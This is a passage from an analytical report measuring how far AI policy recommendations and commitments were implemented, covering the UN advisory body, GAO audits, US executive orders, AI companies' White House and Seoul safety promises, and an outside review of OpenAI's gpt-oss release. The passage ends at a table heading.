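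| Affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons | The government affirmed human control in 2022, and Congress endorsed it in the 2025 defence act |

Of the five proposals on spending and talent, Congress substantially adopted one and partly adopted another. Congress or the government acted on both safety proposals, but these required companies and the armed forces to give up little, because NIST's framework is voluntary and the nuclear commitment matched existing policy. The difference therefore doesn't show that Washington cared more about safety than about money. A proposal for compulsory safety tests would have made for a much more demanding comparison.

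The commission's influence is difficult to establish even when its recommendations were adopted. The law behind NIST's framework also had supporters on the House science committee, who had been working on their own AI legislation. Semiconductor companies lobbied for the subsidies, and a worldwide chip shortage in 2021 gave politicians another reason to act. The commission may have improved or hastened these laws, but we would need evidence like that from the Justice Department officials Tama interviewed to credit it with their existence.

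### The United Nations and its seven recommendations

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, set up the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence in October 2023. Its 39 members came from governments, companies, universities and civil society. They made seven recommendations in their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, published on 19 September 2024. Three days later, the UN's member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement that incorporated parts of the advice.

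| Recommendation | Main steps taken |
|---|---|
| International scientific panel on AI | The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 |
| Twice-yearly policy dialogue on AI governance | The General Assembly created an annual dialogue, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027 |
| Exchange for AI standards | International standards organisations opened a shared database in 2025 |
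| Network for building AI skills and capacity | The compact encouraged partnerships but did not create the network |
| Global fund for AI | The compact asked Guterres to propose options for voluntary funding |
| Global framework for AI data | The compact set up a working group on data governance in general |
| AI office within the UN secretariat | A broader office for digital technologies began work in January 2025 |

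The member states have therefore established two of the seven proposed institutions, the panel and the dialogue. The standards database and the digital office are partial equivalents of two others. In the compact, the member states promised cooperation or further study on the capacity network, the fund and the data framework, which would count as plans under the NTSB's definitions.

The two successes are narrower than the advisory body proposed. The panel will summarise scientific evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, but it cannot prescribe policy and will not cover military uses. The dialogue is a forum for governments and others, with no power to make rules. Even so, the United States voted against the appointment of the panel's members, which passed by 117 votes to 2.

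The final report could not have persuaded governments in three days. The advisory body had published an interim report in December 2023, and by April 2024 an early draft of the compact already contained a scientific panel and a dialogue. Members of the body and UN diplomats were working on the same ideas at the same time. The final report may have helped settle details, but it did not introduce the two institutions that governments later created.

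Cost probably explains part of the pattern. A panel of unpaid experts and an annual meeting are cheap, whereas a fund needs governments or companies to contribute every year. The advisory body's report was also further from legal text than the American commissions' drafts. It described institutions and their purposes, and left diplomats to negotiate the text that would create them.

### What the comparisons reveal about salience

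The AI commission's record shows that Congress will adopt some proposals without a disaster, but a disaster might still have made a substantial difference. The 9/11 Commission persuaded Congress to reorganise the intelligence agencies against the wishes of powerful politicians, while the AI commission's clearest safety successes were voluntary standards and a restatement of policy. The AI commission also benefited from sustained concern in Washington about competition with China, which would score 1 for salience, not 0, on the scale in the first section.

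The two AI bodies advised institutions with very different powers, so comparing them does not show whether public attention affects implementation. Congress can pass binding laws and spend money by majority vote, whereas the General Assembly usually seeks consensus and cannot compel its members to fund anything. The public was paying far more attention to AI in 2024 than in 2020, because ChatGPT had appeared in between, yet the UN body did not obviously achieve more than the American commission. The difference in powers is large enough to hide any effect of that attention. It also prevents us from crediting the American commission's results to its draft laws.

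For both the 9/11 Commission and the UN body, politicians agreed more readily to create new institutions than to give them power. The intelligence director has weak control of budgets, and the scientific panel cannot prescribe policy. Anyone counting only whether an institution exists would record both as full successes.

Better evidence would come from an AI proposal that the same legislature considered, in the same wording, before and after a serious accident. Hart and Rudman's proposal for a homeland security agency is a close equivalent for terrorism. Their experience also suggests a reason to draft proposals during quiet periods, because lawmakers who want to pass something after a disaster may choose from what is already written.

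## Audit recommendations and executive orders on AI in US federal agencies

GAO, Congress's audit office, lacks the presidential authority that Frances Fragos Townsend relied on when she pressed agencies to adopt the Robb-Silberman proposals. But GAO and successive presidents have sometimes asked the same agencies for the same things on AI, so we can check how much difference that authority makes.

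### How GAO follows up its advice

GAO addresses each recommendation to a named agency and lists it in a public database with the agency's actions so far. It closes a recommendation as implemented only when the agency provides evidence that it acted. GAO scores 2 for follow-up tracking on the scale in the first section, slightly better than the NTSB, which relies more on recipients' own accounts of what they did.

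By January 2026, federal agencies had implemented 77% of the recommendations GAO had issued five years earlier, according to Legis1, a news service that covers Congress. This figure keeps stalled recommendations in the total, unlike a closure rate. GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025* notes that the office began using a five-year period only that year. A difference between the 77% and GAO's older rates could therefore reflect the new definition rather than a change in agencies' behaviour.

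Only 43% of the NTSB's aviation recommendations had been implemented after five to ten years. The auditors and the NTSB both track their recommendations in public, so tracking probably explains little of the gap. A more likely reason is that auditors often ask an agency to finish a plan or fix its own records, whereas the NTSB often asks a regulator to impose costs on an industry.

GAO publishes several other rates that are easy to confuse with this one:

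- Agencies have implemented about 84% of the more than 4,000 cybersecurity recommendations that GAO has made since 2010. Agencies have had some 15 years to act on the oldest of these and only months to act on the newest.
- Another 77% appears in GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan*. It is the share of 2,148 proposals about duplicated programmes that Congress and agencies had addressed at least partly by March 2026. They had fully addressed 72%.
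- Nearly 80% of the more than 1,150 proposals that GAO has made to Congress since 2000 are closed. A closed proposal is not necessarily one that Congress adopted.

GAO's future implementation rates may also reflect how many recommendations it makes. GAO reported in November 2026 that it made 1,833 new recommendations in fiscal year 2025 but only 1,173 in fiscal year 2026, although it published almost as many reports and other products (663, down from 671). If agencies implement a larger share of the 2026 recommendations, we would need to check whether GAO had left out ones that are harder to implement.

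### Why priority recommendations do worse

GAO writes to agency heads each year about the open recommendations it considers most important. Legis1 describes these letters as a way of holding departments to account. Agencies complete few of the listed recommendations in a year, which suggests that attention from agency heads is not enough to get them implemented.

GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2025) gives the results for the Treasury. The figures for Homeland Security come from HSToday, a homeland security news site, and those for NASA and the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal property and purchasing, come from Legis1.

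| Agency | Priority recommendations at the start | Implemented about a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | 34 | 4 (12%) |
| Homeland Security | 39 | 5 (13%) |
| General Services Administration | 8 | 2 (25%) |
| NASA | 4 | 0 |
| **All four** | **85** | **11 (13%)** |

The gap between 13% and 77% looks enormous, but the first figure covers about one year and the second covers five. To compare them, suppose that agencies implement the same share *s* of the remaining recommendations every year. Then:

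share implemented after five years = 1 − (1 − *s*)⁵

For this to equal 77%, *s* must be about 25%. If agencies implemented 13% of the remaining priority recommendations each year, they would have implemented about 50% after five years. By this rough calculation, agencies implement priority recommendations at about half the usual rate. Four agencies are too few for a precise estimate, but the difference in time clearly accounts for much of the apparent gap.

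A selection effect probably explains much of the rest. GAO chooses priority recommendations from those still open, which excludes any that agencies finished quickly. The remaining tasks are often large. The Treasury's four successes were part of continuing work on its accounts and on the financial statements of the whole US government. NASA's unfinished recommendations include making the costs of Artemis, its Moon programme, more transparent.

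The letters may well help, even though the recommendations in them progress slowly. A fair test would compare those recommendations with similar ones left out of the letters, as with the NTSB's Most Wanted List.

### GAO's 35 recommendations on AI

In December 2023, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reported that agencies had not met several legal requirements on their own use of AI. It made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. According to Washington Technology's *Agencies have over 1,200 AI uses planned or in operation, watchdog finds* (2023), GAO asked three central offices to carry out government-wide tasks, 12 agencies to meet requirements specific to them, and 15 to improve their inventories, which are public lists of how they use AI.

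By July 2025 agencies had implemented only four of the 35, or 11%, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). At the usual pace calculated above, they would have implemented about 13 in those 19 months. They had probably made further progress by late 2026. GAO said in November that agencies had acted on its advice about overseeing AI, but did not say how many recommendations they had implemented.

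Disagreement does not explain the slow start. Ten of the 19 agencies agreed with their recommendations, three agreed in part, four took no position and two each rejected one recommendation. By July 2025, three agencies had implemented anything. One of them was the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, which had rejected a recommendation. At least eight of the ten agencies that agreed had therefore implemented nothing.

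Naming the agency that should act achieves little while that agency is waiting for another one. GAO wanted some agencies to write plans for following OMB's guidance on buying and using AI, but OMB had not yet issued it, so they had to wait. OMB published guidance on governing and using AI in March 2024 and replaced it in April 2025, so agencies that had started on their plans faced new instructions.

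GAO's AI recommendations were also unusual because many asked agencies to do what a law or executive order already required and they had failed to do. We would expect a low implementation rate for such recommendations, so that rate is weak evidence of how agencies treat GAO's advice in general.

A GAO recommendation may have helped get one of these tasks done where an executive order alone had not. In December 2020 President Trump ordered the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, to list programmes that rotate staff between agencies and work out how those programmes could bring in more AI expertise. GAO was still asking for this three years later, and OPM had done it by July 2025. But President Biden had also made hiring AI specialists a priority by then, so OPM had another reason to act.

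### The first AI orders

Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) examined three binding measures line by line in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*. Trump's AI Leadership Order of 2019 promoted research and required agencies to plan how they would regulate AI. His Trustworthy AI Order of December 2020 set principles for the government's own use of AI, and the AI in Government Act of 2020 required guidance and better staffing.

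The researchers divided the three measures into 45 requirements whose deadlines, if any, had passed. In October and November 2022 they searched for public evidence that agencies had met each one.

| Measure | Requirements | Implemented | Not implemented | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Leadership Order | 23 | 9 (39%) | 1 | 13 |
| Trustworthy AI Order | 16 | 2 (13%) | 2 | 12 |
| AI in Government Act | 6 | 1 (17%) | 4 | 1 |
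| **All** | **45** | **12 (27%)** | **7 (16%)** | **26 (58%)** |

The paper's main text gives 11 implemented requirements, but its detailed tables add up to 12, which matches its figure of 27%. The 26 requirements whose status is unknown are a more important source of uncertainty. The true share implemented would be 84% if agencies had met all of them without publishing evidence, and 27% if they had met none.

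Even so, the study shows that authority did not guarantee implementation. Agencies had missed legal deadlines for guidance on using AI, for a new category of federal AI jobs and for estimates of how many AI specialists the government needed. Some of the 12 successes were also late. OMB issued its guidance on regulating AI about 16 months after the deadline, and a report on cloud computing for AI research was about as late.

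Several factors may explain the low rate for the Trustworthy AI Order. Trump signed it after losing the 2020 election, and Lawrence and colleagues suggest that agencies may take an order less seriously if they expect it to lapse. Agencies also had less time to carry it out than they had for the 2019 order. More of its requirements fell into the unknown category, so differences in what agencies published may account for part of the gap.

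### Did deadlines help?

Whether a requirement has a deadline is part of how specific it is, and these three measures included some requirements with deadlines and some without. The counts below combine the paper's separate results for each measure.

| | With a deadline | Without a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Implemented | 7 (27%) | 5 (26%) |
| Not implemented | 7 (27%) | 0 |
| Unknown | 12 (46%) | 14 (74%) |
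| **Total** | **26** | **19** |

Researchers could confirm that agencies had implemented almost the same share of dated and undated requirements. This seems to contradict *By the Numbers* (2023), from Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), which says that dated requirements in earlier AI orders did considerably better than undated ones. The two differ partly because that statement leaves out the AI in Government Act, whose four dated requirements all failed. In the two orders alone, agencies had implemented 7 of 22 dated requirements (32%) and 4 of 17 undated ones (24%), a gap that could easily be due to chance.

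Leaving out the unknown cases would misleadingly make deadlines look harmful, because agencies would appear to have implemented only half of the requirements with deadlines and all of those without. This difference comes from how the researchers classified missing evidence. When they found no sign that an agency had met a requirement, they could mark it as not implemented if it had a deadline, but otherwise they usually had to mark it as unknown, because the agency could still be working on it.

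Deadlines most clearly helped outsiders tell whether requirements had been implemented. The researchers could determine this for 54% of requirements with deadlines but only 26% of those without. Deadlines may also make agencies more likely to act, but the sample is too small to show this.

### Nobody knew which agencies had to comply

Two requirements applied to many agencies, so Lawrence and colleagues could study compliance with them in more detail. The 2019 order required agencies with regulatory powers to publish plans for regulating AI, but the government never published a list of these agencies. The researchers asked a member of the responsible committee and received no answer. They identified 41 agencies that were likely covered and found that, 18 months after the deadline, only five had published a plan.

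Complying could take very little work. OMB supplied a template with five questions, and the Department of Energy answered "None" to all of them, while the Department of Health and Human Services listed 11 relevant laws and four planned regulatory actions. Therefore, neither cost nor a shortage of AI experts fully explains why 36 agencies published nothing. Agencies can also fail to complete a small request if nobody is clearly responsible for it and nobody checks.

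The Trustworthy AI Order required agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses. It exempted the military, intelligence agencies and independent regulators, but might have covered 220 other departments and smaller agencies. How poorly these agencies complied depends on which of them we count.

| Agencies counted | Number | No published inventory |
|---|---|---|
| All that the order might cover | 220 | 168 (76%) |
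| Those with more than 400 employees | 125 | 78 (62%) |
| Those already known to use AI | 49 | 23 (47%) |

The 47% is the fairest measure of failure because an earlier study had found AI projects at all 49 agencies in the last group, so those that published no list have less excuse. Many of the 220 may have had no AI to report, and the order did not say whether such agencies should publish an empty list.

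Counting published inventories overstates how much the order achieved, because not all of them were complete. Customs and Border Protection had a public website about the facial recognition it used on travellers, but its parent department's inventory left the system out. The housing department reported no AI uses, although the earlier study had found some there.

Lawrence and colleagues attribute agencies' noncompliance to a lack of expertise, staff and committed leadership, and say vague instructions made it worse. Their evidence is stronger for the vague instructions, because they showed that the orders left basic questions unanswered. They did not measure agencies' staffing or test whether better-staffed agencies complied more often.

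After the researchers released their first findings in December 2022, at least eight agencies published an inventory or an explanation. All but one belonged to a group over which OMB has extra financial authority. Public criticism, possibly along with pressure from the White House, may have prompted the agencies to publish. But Congress also wrote the inventory requirement into law that month, which gave agencies another reason to comply.

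### Biden's 150 requirements

Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, was far more precise than Trump's orders. It covered AI safety, civil rights, immigration, government hiring and much else. Stanford HAI divided it into 150 requirements and found that 108 (72%) had deadlines, nearly all within a year. The order made more than 50 named bodies mainly responsible for tasks, but it assigned 13 requirements to all agencies or to a loosely defined group.

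The White House also reported on progress, which it had seldom done for the earlier orders. After 90 days it published a list of completed actions. Stanford researchers looked for separate evidence of each and reported the results in *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (Stanford HAI, 2024).

| Requirements claimed as completed | Number | Confirmed | In progress | Not verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
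| Due within 90 days | 21 | 11 (52%) | 8 | 2 |
| Due later, or no deadline | 10 | 4 (40%) | 5 | 1 |

By day 180, Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* could confirm 49 (71%) of the 69 requirements that were due and that the White House said agencies had completed.

The two rows are a poor test of the effect of deadlines because the second covers only those tasks, among all that were undated or due later, that the White House reported as finished. Even with that advantage, their confirmed rate was slightly lower, but ten cases are too few to tell whether the difference is real.

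Agencies may have met some of the requirements that the Stanford researchers could not confirm. Some of the evidence was sensitive, such as the risks that agencies had found in power grids and other critical infrastructure. Secrecy was harder to justify in other cases. For example, the Department of Transportation had reportedly set up a working group on AI, but the researchers could find no mention of it outside the White House's list. The Australian auditors who checked agencies' claims could demand internal records, so their findings are stronger evidence of exaggeration than Stanford's.

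GAO also had access to officials and internal documents, and it found a much higher rate of implementation. Agencies had fully implemented all 13 of the order's management and hiring requirements that GAO checked (GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024)). However, GAO had selected requirements that were due by March 2024 and had clear deliverables, so the 100% rate does not apply to the whole order.

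Many of the 13 were also easy to satisfy. They included setting up a White House council and issuing instructions for AI inventories. For two, officials only had to "consider" something, the word inquiry experts warn against. One agency finished its task in late June, about three months after the last deadline, but GAO still counted it as fully implemented.

### Why Biden's order did better

Among requirements whose deadlines had passed, researchers confirmed that agencies had implemented 7 of 26 (27%) in the earlier measures and 49 of 69 (71%) in Biden's order. Including undated requirements leaves the rate for the earlier measures at 27%, because dated and undated requirements were confirmed at about the same rate. Agencies had also had much longer to carry out the earlier requirements when the researchers checked.

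Something other than having a deadline must therefore explain most of the difference. Stanford HAI attributes it to the clearer tasks and responsibilities in Biden's order, helped by public tracking and attention from Congress. Two members of the Stanford team had written the earlier study and recommended similar changes, so they had some stake in this conclusion. The conclusion is still plausible, because the earlier orders had caused a lot of confusion about which agencies had to act.

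But much else had changed too. ChatGPT had appeared a year before Biden's order and made AI a national political issue. Biden signed his order with more than a year left in office, whereas Trump signed the Trustworthy AI Order with only weeks left. The White House's progress reports may also have helped researchers find evidence of work that they would previously have counted as unknown.

One explanation Stanford HAI offers for the order's short deadlines is that Biden asked agencies to do things they had already started. If so, agencies would have met some of the confirmed requirements without the order. Agency plans or budgets from before October 2023 could show which ones.

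Agencies completed at least 49 of Biden's requirements in six months but only four of GAO's 35 AI recommendations in 19 months. The president's authority probably contributed to the difference. But much of the unfinished work on GAO's list came from earlier presidential orders, so authority seems to matter most when the White House also says who should act and checks whether they do.

### Repeal and the 2025 AI Action Plan

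Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. This ended the order's continuing duties and any deadlines that had not yet passed. A president can issue an executive order more quickly than Congress can pass a law, but the next president can rescind it just as quickly.

Some of the policies remained in force in July 2025. Agencies still had to appoint a chief AI officer, a Biden administration requirement that the Trump administration's replacement guidance kept. They also still had to publish AI inventories every year. GAO listed both among 94 government-wide requirements in current laws, orders and guidance. A count of what agencies had implemented under Biden's order in 2024 would therefore not show which policies later ended and which continued on a different legal basis.

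Another order from January 2025 called for an AI action plan and for changes to OMB's guidance on AI. OMB issued the new guidance in April, and the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July. Both tasks went to officials close to the president, who had just returned to office, so they are an easy test of whether agencies follow orders.

GAO describes the plan's contents as recommended policy actions for federal agencies and did not use the plan as a source for its list of 94 requirements. Critics said the plan did not set timelines or name responsible agencies, the same omissions that had made Trump's earlier orders hard to track.

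In July 2025 Trump made parts of the plan binding by signing executive orders on faster permits for data centres, exports of American AI, and ideological bias in the AI models that the government buys. The order on bias required OMB to issue guidance to agencies by 20 November 2025, and outsiders can check whether it met that deadline.

These orders do not show how many of the plan's other recommendations agencies have carried out. To calculate a rate, researchers would first have to divide the plan into separate actions and decide which agency should take each one, as Stanford did for Biden's order. Even then, they could rarely say that an agency had failed to carry out an action with no deadline. They would probably have to classify many actions as unknown, as Lawrence and colleagues did with 14 of the 19 undated requirements in the earlier measures.

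## AI companies' promises to the White House

Federal agencies had no right to refuse Biden's executive order, but AI companies could have refused the voluntary promises that the White House sought from them. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to eight commitments in July 2023. Eight more followed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised to:

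- test their models for dangerous abilities, using both staff and outside experts (known as red-teaming)
- share information about risks with governments and each other
- protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- mark AI-generated sound and images so that people can identify them
- publish their models' abilities, limits and safety results
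- research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
- apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change, and help people learn about it

These promises resemble recommendations that the addressee has already accepted. On the scale in the first section, they score 2 for a named addressee, because each signatory could act on its own authority, and 2 for political salience, because AI was constantly in the news. They score 0 for follow-up tracking, because the White House set up no way to monitor them. They score 0 or 1 for specificity, depending on the commitment, and none defined what would count as success.

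Companies could also dispute which models the promises covered. The July 2023 text applied only to models more powerful than any then available, including GPT-4, so a signatory that never surpassed GPT-4 could claim it had released no covered models. The September version applied instead to models more powerful than the signatory's own best one.

### Turning eight promises into 480 scores

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator required; news reports and leaks did not count.

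Two researchers scored all 480 cases separately and agreed on 363 (75.6%). The whole team settled the rest. Random guessing with about the same share of yes answers would have produced agreement about half the time, so the researchers' agreement was roughly halfway between chance and perfect consistency. They attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the commitments.

The seventh commitment shows how much interpretation the indicators required. In one sentence, companies "commit generally" to several broad aims, four of which became indicators.

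| Aim in the commitment | Typical evidence that earned the point | Companies that earned it |
|---|---|---|
| Empower trust and safety teams | A named team with enough resources or the authority to address risks | 2 of 16 |
| Advance AI safety research | Published safety research or tools | 12 of 16 |
| Advance privacy | Published privacy research or tools | 10 of 16 |
| Protect children | Work with a child-protection organisation | 11 of 16 |

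In the same sentence, the companies also promised to manage AI's risks proactively, but the researchers made no indicator for that. The researchers could reasonably have scored some companies differently. Adobe got no point for safety research because its work concerned fairness. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

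### Which promises companies kept

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%). Apple, which had signed less than six months before the cut-off date, scored lowest, with four (13%). The results section of Wang and colleagues' published paper gives an average of 53.3%, though the figure ranges from 52% to 54% across different versions of the study.

| Commitment | Average score | Companies with zero |
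|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content | 92% | 1 |
| Public reporting | 64% | 0 |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | 0 |
| Information sharing | 53% | 0 |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 6 |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | 5 |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | 8 |
| Model-weight security | 17% | 11 |

The paper's abstract gives 17% for model-weight security, but its results section gives 22.9%. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, a data analysis company. The researchers gave Palantir all three security points by default because, as far as they knew, it did not develop frontier (the most advanced) models. Counting those points as zero lowers the figure from 22.9% to 17% and raises the number of companies at zero from ten to 11.

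Default points also explain much of the 92% score for marking AI-generated content. Eight companies got full marks because their main models did not produce sound or images, and Amazon got one point because its model did not produce sound. Companies received 36 points for promises that did not apply to them, including Palantir's three. Without those cases, the overall score falls to 220 out of 444, or just under 50%.

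Companies were most likely to do what was cheap or good for business. All 16 had published their models' capabilities, which also advertises the models, and joined a government-run consortium on AI safety. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested for every type of risk listed in the commitments, and only they had an arrangement to share non-public information with the government.

No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI, partly because the scoring was strict. Microsoft and OpenAI had launched a $2 million fund for AI education. The researchers gave OpenAI no credit for it because the fund's description covered AI's capabilities but not its nature, limitations and impact.

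### Did the design of the promises cause the low scores?

Wang and colleagues blame three flaws in the commitments: vague wording, identical demands on very different companies, and no way for the public to check what companies had done. All three flaws made the promises harder to assess, but the scores are weaker evidence that the flaws led companies to do less.

Vague wording did not clearly lower the scores. The researchers considered the seventh commitment the clearest example of vagueness, yet companies averaged 55% on it, slightly above their overall average. Companies did much worse on the more specific promise to set up a programme for detecting insider threats to model weights, for which only Anthropic earned the point on evidence. When the wording was vague, the researchers gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard. This can make vague promises easier to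 fulfil on paper, as with the grades for the 9/11 Commission's vaguer recommendations.

Poor targeting explains some of the zeros. Meta, IBM, Nvidia and Stability AI scored nothing for weight security, but all four let the public download the weights of the models the researchers examined. Protecting those weights mattered only before release. The promise was more relevant to OpenAI, which keeps its weights secret and earned two of the three points. Poor targeting also raised some scores, because companies got default points for promises that did not apply to them.

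The effect of public verification is harder to test because the White House checked none of the companies. The eight companies that published their own accounts of how they were keeping the promises averaged 67%, compared with 40% for the other eight. Six of the self-reporting companies belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safe development of advanced AI. The two non-members, Inflection and Salesforce, averaged only 43%, so self-reporting probably explains little of the gap. Self-reports could also raise scores simply by giving the researchers more evidence.

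### Secrecy, size and earlier practices

The low score for weight security could reflect secrecy rather than a failure to act. The companies had not promised to publish their security measures, and detailed descriptions could help thieves. A company that scored zero on this commitment may therefore still have a strong security programme. However, Anthropic could confirm that it had an insider-threat programme without revealing how it worked.

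Secrecy is a much weaker explanation for the other low scores. A company that offers rewards for finding flaws has to tell outsiders about the rewards, yet eight companies scored zero on that commitment. Companies had also explicitly promised to publish their safety evaluations, which they could not do in secret. Only five earned the point for publishing these evaluations, compared with all 16 for publishing capabilities.

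Even this comparison depends on how strictly the researchers read the promise. Apple, Cohere, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia had published some safety evaluations but did not earn the point, in most cases because they had reported nothing on severe risks such as chemical or biological weapons. Counting any published safety evaluation would raise the number of companies earning the point from five to ten. The other six had published none.

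Company size does not predict the scores well. Apple and Nvidia, the two most valuable listed companies in the world at the end of 2024, scored 13% and 50%. Anthropic, then a much smaller private company, scored 80%.

Membership of the Frontier Model Forum is a far better predictor. Its six members at the time (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta) had the six highest scores, averaging 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. Membership itself earned two points for sharing information, but without those two indicators the averages are still 73% and 42%.

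The July 2023 signatories also did better than the September group, averaging 69.0% against 44.6%, but this is largely the same pattern, because six of the seven July signatories belonged to the forum. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the September average. One company is too few to be sure, but there is little sign that signing early helped on its own. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signatories' existing business practices were closer to what the White House wanted.

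Companies clearly earned some points for things they did before making the promises. Salesforce earned its child-protection point with a source from 2019, and two of Meta's points rest on projects documented in 2022. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI each earned the point for outside red-teaming by taking part in a single public event in August 2023, the month before they signed. These are only seven of the 256 points awarded, but newer documents can also describe old practices. The study therefore measures whether companies' conduct matched the promises. To measure whether the promises changed that conduct, researchers would also need to score the same companies on their conduct before July 2023, or score similar companies that never signed.

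### A kept promise can still mean little

In mid-2024 the AI news site Transformer asked outside experts how well companies were keeping their promises. In the resulting article, *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman said that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta offered rewards for finding flaws but excluded important ones, such as ways to make a model help with misuse. This arguably complied because the commitment was loosely worded.

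Transformer also reported that OpenAI's reward programme excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks on the same commitment, saying it had expanded the programme to include model issues. OpenAI may have changed its rules between the two assessments, but the document the researchers cited dates from 2023, so they and Transformer more likely judged the same programme differently.

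The red-teaming scores have a similar weakness, because a yes-or-no score based on one model cannot show whether a company tests thoroughly every time. OpenAI got full marks for its tests of o1, released in late 2024. But an OpenAI whistleblower had told The Washington Post that the company squeezed testing of an earlier model, GPT-4o, into one week and planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe.

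### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which are policies for managing severe risks from their most advanced models. Each framework had to set thresholds above which the company would consider a risk intolerable. The companies also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below their thresholds. According to the law firm Freshfields, they agreed to publish the thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Four more companies signed later.

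The promise to publish was more specific than the White House commitments, because it set a deadline and required a public document. By late 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories (60%) had published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, names six companies that had not: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The other two were IBM, which had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts all eight, including all three Chinese signatories, as having broken the promise.

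Three of the 12 frameworks, those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, existed before the summit. Nine of the 17 other signatories (53%) published one afterwards. Frontier Model Forum members again did better. All six members in Wang and colleagues' study had published a framework, compared with six of the 14 other signatories. Membership earned no points in this comparison, so the scoring doesn't explain the difference.

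Publishing a document also requires much less of a company than agreeing to stop developing a model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. A framework combining the best score on each criterion would have reached 54%, so companies could have scored much higher by adopting the strongest parts of each other's frameworks.

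The criteria required more than the Seoul text did, so these percentages are not compliance rates. They also measure what companies wrote, not what they did. But some of the weaknesses directly affect the Seoul promises. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and thresholds often relied on subjective words such as "severe". Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. A company that publishes such a framework has kept its promise to publish one, but the wording leaves it room to avoid stopping development as promised.

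Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their frameworks in later versions without clearly explaining why. Several companies measured risk relative to competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry as each company uses the others to justify its own. California and the European Union have since brought such frameworks into law, but the legal duties differ from the original promises.

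### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic had one of the best records on both sets of promises. But in February 2026 it dropped a commitment in its own safety policy to stop developing more capable models if it could not make them safe enough, whatever its competitors did. The company argued that pausing alone would not make the world safer if less careful developers carried on, because they would set the pace of development.

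Anthropic's argument has some merit, since one company's pause does not stop the others. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. A promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company, so it offers little protection if the company can withdraw it once competition intensifies. A rule that applied to every developer would address both problems, but no company can impose one alone.

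The case also fits the pattern that larger requests are less likely to be implemented. Anthropic had written the commitment itself, had full authority to carry it out and was under close public scrutiny, so neither disagreement with someone else's advice nor unclear responsibility can explain the reversal. The company attributed it to what it would lose to competitors by keeping the commitment.

A count of broken promises would not include this change, because Anthropic withdrew the commitment without announcing that the conditions for a pause had been met. The Seoul promise not to develop models with intolerable risks applies regardless of what competitors do, but each signatory sets its own thresholds and can revise them.

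## Outside reviewers' recommendations to AI developers

The White House never checked whether AI companies kept their promises, but some companies have asked outsiders to examine their safety work and recommend improvements. These reviewers see internal documents that Wang and colleagues could not use when they scored the promises. But they depend on the company for access, and until recently they often needed its permission to publish.

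### A review with a 14-day limit

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, called gpt-oss, which anyone can download and modify. A company cannot recall such a model if people misuse it. Before the release, OpenAI therefore ran experiments to estimate how much the larger model could help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks if someone modified it for that purpose.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method. The reviewers read a draft paper and some non-public details, and OpenAI held a one-hour session where they could question the people who wrote the paper.

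According to METR, OpenAI set narrow rules for the recommendations. Each had to be relevant to catastrophic risk and concern either additional tests or better ways of drawing out the model's dangerous abilities. OpenAI also had to be able to carry it out within 14 business days, using data it could obtain. METR did not consider whether OpenAI should release the model.

The recommendations went to OpenAI's researchers and its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviewed the experiments. OpenAI then told METR which ones it adopted and why it rejected the others. On the scale in the first section, these recommendations score 2 for a named addressee and 0 for the size of the ask. The 14-day rule also gave each one an implied deadline. Few recommendations in earlier sections had such favourable conditions.

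### Two counts of the same recommendations

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. The table below shows how many OpenAI implemented, by METR's count. The figures for the 11 less urgent recommendations come from subtracting the highly urgent ones from the totals.

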